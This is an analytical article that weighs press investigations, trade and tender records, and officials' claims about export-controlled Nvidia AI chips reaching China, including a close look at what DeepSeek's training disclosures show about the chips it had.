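The Times partly made up for the lack of information about users by working with C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. C4ADS searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents for the restricted chips and found buyers on the Entity List as well as large state-affiliated universities. The documents were useful because the vendors had no part in writing them. But they cover different purchases from those described in the interviews, and a university's tender doesn't show who received the 2,000 chips.

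In an investigation that same month, The Information reported that a broker who called himself William had arranged an order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a Chinese electrical appliance company. Epoch AI quotes the story's statement that the order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff.

### A billion dollars in three months

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that distributors in the Chinese provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the United States began to require a licence for the H20. Its reporters examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoke to several people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to PC Gamer. The most widely available product was the B200, which the distributors sold in racks.

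One of the largest B200 sellers was a company in Anhui whose name translates as "Gate of the Era", according to documents seen by the Financial Times. It was founded only that February. A Shanghai group with the same name, registered on the same day, owned all of it. Epoch AI puts the company's reported sales at almost $400 million.

These findings are more reliable than the 2024 stock claims because a contract records a price that a buyer accepted. They also concern the B200, which nobody could lawfully sell to a Chinese buyer without a licence, and the US government was not granting any. An A100 in Shenzhen might have been bought lawfully before October 2022, but if a B200 is in China, someone almost certainly broke the rules, even if no one knows who.

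Some sellers advertised the newer B300 before they could have had it in stock, according to 3DTested's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. They may have been taking preorders or just trying to attract customers.

Nvidia told the newspaper that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it services only authorised products. In that statement, Nvidia gave customers a reason to avoid smuggled chips but did not dispute any particular contract, and customers evidently kept buying.

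### Gamers Nexus on camera

Gamers Nexus, an American outlet that reviews computer hardware, released a film of about three hours on 17 August 2025. Its editor, Steve Burke, and a small crew had booked 20 days of hotels in Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Taipei and several other cities. According to Gamers Nexus' *The Nvidia AI GPU Black Market* (2025), they recorded more than 12 hours of interviews, and each person in the film led them to at least one other person.

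The journalists met middlemen, users, and repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards and rebuild controlled cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. These repairs weaken Nvidia's argument about service, at least for individual cards, though a repair shop in Shenzhen may not be able to support a large data centre.

The film is especially good at showing how the trade works. Viewers can see the hardware and judge how a speaker answers, which they can't do with an anonymous quotation in a newspaper. One interviewee, a Chinese national living in the United States, described buying video cards there, stripping them and shipping the chips to companies in China. If true, this is an admission of an export violation, and people seldom make such admissions falsely. The crew also found a pile of chips that are now under export control. Their owner, a professor, stressed that he had obtained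 them legally, and he may well have, given how often the rules have changed.

Other parts of the film's evidence are weaker. A viewer of the channel, not the crew, met the smuggler the film calls "The Plug", who tested chips in the back of a Prius. Finding each source through the previous one also tends to keep a reporter inside one circle of acquaintances, who may share the same rumours. Burke describes the market as worth billions of dollars a year, but interviews with a few participants can't establish that. The crew asked the Commerce Department for comment and got no reply.

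### Chinese-owned buyers in California

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (25 November 2026) looked at Nvidia's customers instead of vendors in China. The reporters started from corporate filings and court records, with analysis by C4ADS.

The first company was RiCloud AI in San Jose. Nvidia accepted it as a partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later made it a preferred cloud partner. Its parent company is based in Shenzhen, and CBS found that the parent's chief executive has a degree from a university run by the Chinese military. *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that RiCloud had signed a $120 million agreement to lease 300 B300 servers to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher,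 2026) adds that the lease was worth almost 200 times the whisky company's profit of $609,000 the year before.

CBS also examined Aivres, the affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. It cited a New York Times analysis of trade records, which found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Computers with Blackwell chips made up around $3 billion of this.

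A customer that small taking 300 AI servers is a red flag, a warning sign that obliges a seller to ask further questions. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a change of business. CBS did not report that the 300 servers had gone to China, and the US government has not accused RiCloud or Aivres of wrongdoing, as AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) points out. The report does not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing either. Sales inside the United States to a Chinese-owned company needed no licence, so CBS found a gap in the rules and some companies that may have used it, but did not prove any diversion.

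A second CBS News story, *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026, updated 4 December), covers a Southeast Asian company that Nvidia calls a "core" partner. It reports that the Chinese government owns part of the company and that the company works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. This is again evidence about ownership and business ties, which could justify an inspection but can't replace one.

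Coverage of a Wall Street Journal investigation from November 2025 shows how easily readers lose this distinction. The investigation found that INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in 32 racks operated by a company in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* correctly described this as a legal rental of computing power. The headline of PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia … chips made their way to China* wrongly said that the chips themselves had gone to China. The Journal identified the user and the number of chips, which investigations of smuggling rarely manage, but the case did not involve smuggling.

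The table applies the five points of a complete report to the main investigations.

| Investigation | Left the declared buyer | Reached China | User identified | Rule broken | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, July 2024 | No | Yes for six chips; vendors' word for the rest | No | Very likely for the six | Six carried; otherwise vendors' claims |
| New York Times, August 2024 | No | Well supported for one shipment | Some buyers in tenders, but not of that shipment | Very likely | Over 2,000 in one shipment |
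| Financial Times, July 2025 | No | Yes, from contracts and witnesses | Mostly sellers | Almost certain for B200s | Over $1 billion worth |
| Gamers Nexus, August 2025 | Partly, by participants' own accounts | Yes | Some individuals | Yes, by one participant's account | No usable total |
| CBS News, November 2026 | No | No | Owners and one lessee | None alleged | 300 servers in one lease |

The first column is nearly empty because reporters in Shenzhen see the chips after someone has removed them from the official supply chain, while reporters using American company records see them before any go missing.

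### What a seller's word is worth

Sellers may exaggerate their stock. CNAS had sellers' stock figures for some of the online listings it collected. The figures averaged around 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of individual cards. Added up, they implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, a total that CNAS considers unreliable. Its median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 was about 140,000 chips. Sellers are unlikely to have had most of a year's supply unsold when customers were paying double and waiting weeks for delivery.

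Double counting would explain much of this. Most of these sellers are brokers, who look for a supplier after they have found a customer. If five brokers can all call the same warehouse of 1,000 chips, a reporter who contacts all five will hear about 5,000 chips, even if none of the brokers lies.

Different newspapers may also be reporting the same shipments. CNAS notes that six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. Six newsrooms are unlikely to make the same mistake, so this is good evidence that the trade exists, but it is weaker evidence of how much is smuggled. Most sources insist on anonymity or use a nickname like "William", so readers can't tell whether two outlets interviewed the same person about the same shipment.

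Deals also fall through. The smuggling ring behind the Hao Global case in Texas tried to obtain around 7,000 chips, according to The Wire China, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. The two figures may not cover exactly the same transactions, but if this ring is typical, adding up orders will give a total several times higher than the number of chips that reach China.

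Some offers are probably frauds by sellers who plan to take a deposit and disappear, and a reader can't identify them from the advertisement alone. Amir (2026), in *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, reported on 1 December that a Chinese reseller claimed to have servers ready to ship to Russia. The reseller might have had servers that a data centre no longer wanted, access to somebody else's servers, or no servers at all. Even if the offer was real, it isn't evidence of smuggling into China, because the reseller said the servers were in Malaysia.

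Prices are more informative than stock, because a vendor who asks far more than his neighbours will lose customers. In November 2026 The Washington Post sent reporters back to Huaqiangbei, where vendors quoted $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight advanced chips, up from $2 million two months earlier (Shalev, 2026, *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put the American price of the same server at $500,000 to $600,000. The vendors were therefore asking at least five times the American price, compared with the one and a half to two times that Epoch AI used for chips smuggled up to the end of 2025.

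These were asking prices and may not be what anyone paid. But a rise of that size suggests chips had become much harder to bring into China, even though vendors still said they could supply them. At around the same time, sellers elsewhere were trying to sell off B300s. In *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, Stan (2026) reports that the reseller GPU Mart attributed a surge in sales to the new American rule on remote access. High prices in Shenzhen and surplus servers abroad could both occur if the main obstacle was getting servers across the border. They also make smuggling more profitable, so the price alone can't show whether the amount getting through went up or down.

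### What later cases bore out

The Financial Times story has held up best. It repeatedly mentioned Super Micro as the assembler of servers popular on the black market, eight months before prosecutors unsealed their indictment of the company's co-founder. It also mentioned Dell and Asus products. Reuters had found Super Micro and Dell servers with restricted chips in Chinese tenders even earlier (*China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*). The indictment also supports the Financial Times on the chip model, because it describes diversions of B200s from April 2025, as Epoch AI notes.

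The amounts are also compatible. The three weeks in which at least $510 million of Super Micro servers allegedly went to China fall within the newspaper's three months. If those servers sold at the markup Epoch AI usually assumes, Chinese customers would have paid roughly $770 million to $1 billion, so this one alleged scheme could account for most of the newspaper's total. In that case, either the reporters had mostly seen contracts for that scheme's servers, or the whole trade was well above $1 billion. Epoch AI could not tell how much the two amounts overlap, so adding them together could count some servers twice.

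The Information got an important detail right more than a year before prosecutors described something very similar. In December 2024 it reported that Nvidia, prompted by the Commerce Department, had asked Super Micro and Dell to check on their customers in Southeast Asia. Five people involved in smuggling said they had got past Super Micro's recent inspections. The Super Micro indictment describes the same kind of deception, using dummy servers, and Sun's guilty plea makes the wider scheme more credible. The anonymous smugglers seem to have told the truth about their methods, which are easier to be honest about than the size of their business.

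In early August 2025, less than two weeks before Gamers Nexus released its film, federal agents arrested the two suspects in the ALX Solutions case, according to Bloomberg's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025). The arrests made the film's account of American suppliers more plausible, but they did not confirm what anyone in the film had said.

Several of the largest claims remain uncorroborated. Prosecutors in the main cases have not identified the $103 million shipment that the trader described to The New York Times, William's order for the appliance company, or the sales by Gate of the Era. That is only weak evidence against the claims. Gate of the Era's business was legal where it took place, so China may never bring a case, and an American case would need evidence about whoever exported the servers. The CBS findings about RiCloud were less than two weeks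 old in early December 2026, too recent for the absence of charges to mean much.

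## Trade, tender and revenue records

Chip sales also leave records written for customs officers, auditors and shareholders. The people who write them seldom have a reason to impress a reporter, so the price in a university's contract is more credible than one a vendor quotes in person. But the records serve other purposes, such as calculating import duty, and analysts have sometimes drawn conclusions about smuggling that the records can't support.

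### Who writes the records

The exporter or its broker files a customs declaration for each shipment, giving a tariff code, a description of the goods, their quantity and value, and the names of the sender and receiver. Tariff codes cover broad classes such as computer parts, so a gaming card and a controlled AI chip can have the same code. Researchers therefore search the free-text descriptions. Governments publish monthly totals by code, and data companies sell individual declarations from only some countries.

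A bill of lading is the carrier's receipt for cargo, and it names the shipper, the receiver and the goods. Public US bills of lading mostly cover sea freight, but AI servers usually travel by air. Panjiva's *Nvidia Corporation*, a page in a commercial database, lists 153 shipments into the United States in records going back to 2007. Nvidia's annual revenue is now more than $130 billion, so these records cover almost none of its trade.

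A Chinese public university that wants a server publishes a call for bids with a specification, which shows only what the university wants. It later publishes an award notice with the winner and the price, and sometimes the contract. *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews, reports that Chinese law requires the purchasing body to check that a supplier can deliver before it announces the winner. An award is therefore good evidence that the supplier had the chips or could get them, although delivery comes later.

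Accountants who compile a company's revenue by country have to choose how to assign each customer to a country, such as by invoice address, place of delivery or head office location. For Nvidia, this choice shifted more than $20 billion of reported revenue to Singapore.

### What C4ADS counted

C4ADS (2026), the non-profit that had helped The New York Times and CBS, published a study on 9 September that used Chinese procurement documents and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The study also examined who owns Megaspeed.

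An earlier C4ADS fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, dates the contracts between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. The chips were often part of large orders for many products. Many sellers were regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. The buyers were in at least six cities.

C4ADS counted only chips that a document or trade record mentioned explicitly. This cautious rule leaves out any server whose description gives no chip model. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, partly for this reason and partly because the contracts cover only about six months.

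A chip's model name is a fairly good sign that it needs an export licence, because the licence rules depend on performance. The name is a weaker sign of a violation, because some of the A100s and A800s may have reached China before those models needed a licence.

Only one of the fact sheet's four examples of purchases is an awarded contract for a named AI chip, in which a state research institute bought four A100s. Peking University's health science centre bought an Nvidia network switch, a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server. Minzu University bought a "facial recognition server" with no chip named. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the tender. By its own rule, C4ADS should not have counted the other three among the 56 chips, but a reader could easily take all four as a sample of what it counted.

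Customs descriptions are even harder to classify. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. One consignment from Malaysia was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand and the H100 is a data-centre chip. The group suspected a deliberate disguise, but that seems unlikely because the label names the H100. A clerk may have confused two product names, in which case the consignment could have contained either product.

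Another label read "A100 GPU baseboard", which All Eyes on Wagner took to mean an A100 card. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips, as The Wire China explains, so a count of the chips shipped could be wrong by a factor of eight. The exporter on the Malaysian papers was a freight forwarder, and the group could not identify the real supplier. For the Chinese buyer, it found only an address in a high-tech zone in Chengdu. Its suggestion that the chips would probably benefit a Huawei computing centre in the city is little more than a guess.

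The Vietnamese shipments in the same investigation are better evidence. A Vietnamese company sent a Hong Kong firm 8 A100s in July 2024 and 16 in October. Both appear to belong to the same electronics manufacturer in Suzhou. C4ADS's 50 shipments went through some of the same countries in overlapping years and may include some of these six, so adding the two totals could count some shipments twice.

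Trade data also can't show that the server leaving a country is the one that came in. In its work for The New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips. The company also sent "similar server hardware" to Beijing. Those may well have been the same servers, but the company could have kept the restricted ones and exported others.

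### Purchases by blacklisted universities

Reuters searched hundreds of tenders for an April 2024 story and found that ten Chinese buyers had obtained servers with advanced Nvidia chips through tenders fulfilled between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, Taipei Times reported. One buyer was the earthquake administration of Hubei province, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Nvidia told Reuters that the sales were a "negligible fraction" of its business. Old stock was a plausible explanation at the time, because the first of these tenders came only days after the United States widened its restrictions.

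It becomes less plausible each year, though it remains possible for the A100, launched in 2020. Baptista (2026) found in a March report for Reuters that four universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the past year. Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight A100s, and Beihang University bought a workstation with four. Both are on the Entity List. Two more universities had sought similar machines, but it was unclear whether they had bought any.

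An H200 can't be old stock from before the 2022 controls, because the chip came out well after them. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reported on 11 November that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought two H200s in October. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Licensed H200s had been arriving in China since August, so the reseller that supplied the university may have obtained the chips from an approved buyer, or a smuggler may have brought them in. Either way, the university was not an eligible customer, because the policy that allowed some H200 sales left the Entity List restrictions in place.

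The story was based on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. The table lists the chip purchases the story describes, with the price per chip calculated from the totals.

| Buyer | Month in 2026 | Chips | Price in yuan | Price per chip in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institution in Shenzhen | January | 6 A100 | 484,800 | 80,800 |
| Beihang University | April | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,250 |
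| Wuhan University of Technology | June | 1 H100, in a server | 355,000 | 355,000 with the server |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Not given | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| Shenzhen University | September | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,350 |

These 20 chips cost about 3.3 million yuan, or $470,000. Two unrelated buyers paid nearly the same price for an A100, which suggests that the awards were for real goods at a market price.

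The 56 chips in C4ADS's total came to 11,942,350 yuan, or about 213,000 yuan each, far more than universities were paying for an A100. Either many of the chips were H100s or better, or the total includes the servers around them. Which explanation is right affects estimates of the computing power the universities gained, since 56 A100s would equal only about 18 H100e.

Northwestern Polytechnical rented far more chips than it bought. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan per contract. If each contract covered one server, each gave the school eight H200s for seven months at about the price of buying one chip. Hardly any licensed H200s had reached China by then, so the chips were probably either smuggled or located abroad and used remotely. The award notices gave little information about where the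 servers were.

*Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a 19 November CNN report that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted chips in recent years, two of them in the previous few months. CNN and Reuters both relied on the universities' own reports, so their lists probably overlap.

### Requests and hidden chips

Some research on the Chinese military uses calls for bids, which are weaker evidence than awards. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes hundreds of military requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. One laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

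A heading in McFaul and Bresnick's article states that the military "is acquiring" advanced American chips, but the examples under it are requests. They acknowledge that they cannot assess from the documents how much the military uses such chips. One unit asked for computing time on "V100 or A100" chips, and a supplier could have met that request with the V100, an older model below the export limits.

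Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least seven universities supporting the Chinese military were seeking H200s, but it did not establish whether any had obtained them. The October purchase by Northwestern Polytechnical, one of the seven, shows that a request can be a useful early sign.

Searching for model names can also miss purchases. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen. He found that the records frequently described servers containing American chips as domestic systems, so a search for "H100" would have missed those servers.

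The Wire China avoided that problem by searching for sellers instead of chips. It found that 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won contracts from buyers that were blacklisted or whose names the government had concealed. But it could not show that every contract included an Nvidia product, so its count measures business ties rather than chip sales.

### Singapore's $24 billion

In the financial year ending in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue, about $24 billion, to Singapore. Singapore has six million people and no obvious use for that many chips, so some commentators took the figure as a sign that most of them were going on to China.

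Nvidia assigned revenue to countries by billing address. According to its annual report, quoted in NBC Miami (2025), customers use Singapore "to centralize invoicing", while the products "are almost always shipped elsewhere". If a multinational orders servers for a data centre in Japan through its Singapore office, for example, the whole price counts as Singapore revenue. Products shipped to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that the share was below 1 per cent.

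NBC Miami also gives the deliveries to Singapore as about $473 million, which looks like an arithmetic error. That is about 2 per cent of the Singapore billings, not of total revenue. If the billings of about $24 billion were 18 per cent of revenue, 2 per cent of revenue was over $2.6 billion. The annual report therefore sets an upper limit on deliveries that is more than five times the figure in the story.

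The $24 billion is not evidence of diversion, but the explanation about invoices does not rule it out. A front company could use a Singapore billing address and have its servers delivered to Malaysia. Delivery figures would not show whether diversion occurred either, because Nvidia often delivers to server makers rather than end users.

Trade statistics avoid the billing problem, since customs authorities record a declared destination. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) put Malaysia's imports of graphics processors from Taiwan at $6.45 billion for the first four months of that year and raised the concern that some were going on to China. TrendForce gave $5.33 billion for February to April, which is the Tom's Hardware total without January's $1.12 billion. The two articles therefore almost certainly used the same data, so the second does not independently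 confirm the first. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, and import figures cannot show how much of the hardware stayed there.

### Why the documented numbers are so small

The purchases and shipments C4ADS found total about $15 million. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China in three weeks, and The Decoder described a single $103 million shipment. At $25,000 per H100, the 50 shipments C4ADS found would amount to about 540 chips. Adding the universities' 56 chips brings the total to about 600, roughly 1/500 of the 290,000 H100e at the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025. Either most smuggling is missing from these records, or the other totals are much too high.

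Known cases offer a test of the first explanation. In October 2024, Hsu's company, Hao Global, bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but a courier then flew the goods from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. The purchase was worth four-fifths of C4ADS's total for three years of shipments. The goods did not go through Vietnam, India or Malaysia, so the total presumably leaves them out.

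The alleged Super Micro deliveries also fall within C4ADS's period and are far too large to be in its total. If prosecutors are right about those deliveries, the trade data captured less than 3 per cent of the value smuggled. The tender count is similarly low. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors in the Florida case told the court that 400 A100s had gone to China between October 2024 and January 2025. That is seven times as many chips as C4ADS found in six months of contracts.

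Such gaps are likely because smugglers have little reason to name a restricted chip on a customs form, and the logistics company in the Super Micro case allegedly used unmarked boxes. The routes C4ADS found also depend partly on which countries' data it could get. Public tenders leave out purchases by private technology companies, which are the most likely to buy chips by the thousand.

Trade data can still reveal a large flow if sellers describe the goods honestly. According to GZERO Media, Bloomberg used such data to trace more than 1,000 Dell servers with H100s that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company reportedly sold to Russian companies between April and August 2024. At $250,000 each, they would be worth at least $250 million, almost 20 times C4ADS's total for China. If someone had openly sent that many servers from India to China, C4ADS would probably have noticed. Its low total is therefore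 some evidence against large, honestly labelled shipments on the routes it could search, but not against shipments through Singapore or Taiwan, or under false descriptions.

The second explanation is correct for some of the totals. Singapore's $24 billion and Malaysia's $6.45 billion include a great deal of lawful trade, so using them to measure smuggling would greatly overstate it. Estimates that start from criminal cases avoid this problem, though they may have others.

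The tender counts cannot show whether those estimates are too high. Universities buy chips two or four at a time from research budgets, and would probably do so whether smugglers had brought in 100,000 chips or a million. To choose between such totals, researchers need evidence that would vary with the number of chips smuggled, such as a count of the servers missing from data centres in Southeast Asia.

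## Claims by unnamed officials about DeepSeek's chips

Public tenders leave out private technology companies, so much of what is known about those companies' chips comes from unnamed officials. DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, is the best case for judging such claims. American officials and others have made claims about its chips since early 2025, and DeepSeek has published papers about its training. In November 2026 a researcher found a way to check one of the claims against DeepSeek's own models.

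### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper about testing AI research tools, quotes the V3 paper's figure of 2.788 million H800 hours for the full training, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H800 until November 2023, so these numbers aren't evidence of a violation.

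They also don't show how many chips DeepSeek had, because they cover only one training run. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before the restrictions. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper about its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s and acknowledged that it had run earlier experiments on A100s.

### How 50,000 Hoppers became 50,000 H100s

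On 23 January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't discuss them because of export controls. Wang didn't give a source. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis had posted the same number two months earlier, but for "Hopper" chips. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 as well as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China.

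At the end of January, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. By that estimate, only the H100s, a fifth of the total, would have needed a licence when DeepSeek got them. SemiAnalysis did not publish purchase records, so outsiders could not check even this smaller claim. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls.

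The figures of 50,000 and 2,048 chips could both be correct, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one model while using the rest to serve customers or run experiments. Many people nevertheless took the larger figure as proof that DeepSeek had lied about the smaller one.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in a report on DeepSeek that the company "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that were currently restricted. "Reportedly" means that the committee was repeating someone else's claim. "Currently" matters because the H20 had come under the licence requirement that same month, so DeepSeek could have bought nearly all of those chips lawfully and the committee's sentence would still have been true. Nvidia responded that it followed the government's instructions on what it could sell and where.

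Wang's interview and the committee's report may not be independent sources on how many chips DeepSeek had. Neither Wang nor the committee offered their own evidence of the number, and both may well have relied on SemiAnalysis.

### The official of June 2025

In June 2025, Reuters quoted an unnamed senior State Department official as saying DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s. The official also said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls, but would not say whether it had succeeded. DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

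Nvidia can't track chips once its customers resell them, so its denial has limited weight. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s bought after the ban, though far fewer than 50,000. If they knew this independently of the official, their account supports the claim that DeepSeek had some H100s. Their account also contradicts the largest figure in circulation, which makes it more believable, because people spreading a rumour don't usually lower the numbers.

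### Blackwells in Inner Mongolia

The next claims concerned Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Chinese buyers could never lawfully import Blackwell chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was building its new model with thousands of them, all smuggled. According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), The Information reported that smugglers had dismantled the equipment overseas before bringing it into China. Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that it "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond.

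Stripping a data centre after an inspection is more plausible than Nvidia suggested, given the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case. However, that case has no known connection to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek had a reason to want Blackwells, but every large AI developer in China has a motive to get better chips, so this is weak evidence of what DeepSeek did. The Decoder reported that Blackwells have special hardware to speed up sparse attention, a technique in which a model looks at only selected parts of a long text. DeepSeek had also reportedly struggled with chips from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier.

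On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond.

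The official also said that the US expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. That prediction may have been sincere, but it also meant that a failure to find traces would not disprove the claim, since the official could say that DeepSeek had removed them.

### One official, many confirmations

Reuters called the official's statement "U.S. government confirmation" that DeepSeek had the chips. That phrase is too strong for a claim by one unnamed person who gave no evidence, especially since the department that enforces the controls would not comment.

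Other outlets changed the claim as they repeated it. Brandsit's *DeepSeek has broken the embargo* said the official had "confirmed" the use of Blackwells, and attributed the location to "US government findings". Tech Digest's headline said the US was probing DeepSeek, although Reuters had not mentioned a probe. Particle.news' *U.S. Says DeepSeek Trained New AI on Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips* correctly labelled the claim unconfirmed, but said DeepSeek had "likely removed" the identifiers, when the official had only predicted that it would.

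A search that week would have turned up many articles that seemed to agree, but all were based on one conversation with Reuters. The simplest way to notice this is to check each article's source. An article that relies on the Reuters report adds no evidence to it.

It is harder to tell whether the official independently confirmed The Information's story. The official may have seen intelligence that the publication's sources didn't know about. The official may also have read the story, or officials may have been among its sources. If the story didn't mention Inner Mongolia, the official's naming of that location suggests separate knowledge. But the official's statement that DeepSeek had probably copied abilities from American models repeated earlier public allegations by OpenAI and Anthropic.

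Two accounts are independent if one could have turned out differently while the other stayed the same. A customs record and a witness's statement are normally independent, but statements from two officials who read the same intelligence summary are not, even if the officials work in different departments.

### What officials know and what they may want

Officials can have good reasons to withhold the evidence for a claim. If the government learned of the chips from an intercepted message or an informant, publishing the details would show DeepSeek how to prevent the next leak. Prosecutors also keep cases sealed, as they did for two months after Hsu's guilty plea.

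Unpublished records exist in related cases. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that, in the Megaspeed case, a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told Nvidia. An official who had read such letters could be well informed but unable to quote them.

But officials also leak to influence decisions. In February 2026 the administration was still working out the conditions for selling H200s to China, and shipments had stalled. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang argued that sales would discourage Chinese competitors. Two former Biden officials told Reuters that the news about DeepSeek was a reason not to sell. An opponent of the H200 policy inside the government would therefore have stood to gain from the story.

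A supporter of the controls might also have wanted the claim published before DeepSeek released its model. If the model was good, commentators would probably say that the controls had failed to hold China back. The official could already answer that DeepSeek had relied on American chips and models.

Neither of these motives is known to be the official's, and a motive doesn't make a statement false. But a possible motive should change how much a reader infers from the timing and the choice of details. A named official risks more by being wrong. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said publicly in the summer of 2026 that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network. He didn't publish his evidence either, but journalists and senators can ask him about it again.

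### What a model's quality reveals about its chips

Much of the early suspicion about DeepSeek began with the quality of its models. V3 seemed too good for 2,048 chips, so people concluded that DeepSeek must have more. This inference is weak because developers differ a lot in how much computing they need for the same result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation, states that V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per word fragment on very long texts as its predecessor. That figure is for running the model, not training it, but anyone who assumed the old design would overestimate the computation by almost a factor of four. Developers can also copy abilities from a stronger model, which makes quality an even weaker guide to computing.

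Published details of the training are a better starting point. Researchers estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about three times as much computing as training V3. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, which are the learned numbers a model uses for any given token, or word fragment. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

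At V3's efficiency, that would take 8.2 million H800 hours, or five and a half months on the same 2,048 chips. DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro on chips it had bought lawfully if it was willing to wait or had a few thousand more. This estimate leaves out failed runs, experiments and later training stages, but it shows that neither the size nor the quality of V4 proves that DeepSeek had Blackwells.

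Estimating the number of chips from the formula also requires a guess about how long training took. V3's 2.788 million GPU hours could mean 2,048 chips running for 57 days or 50,000 chips running for 56 hours.

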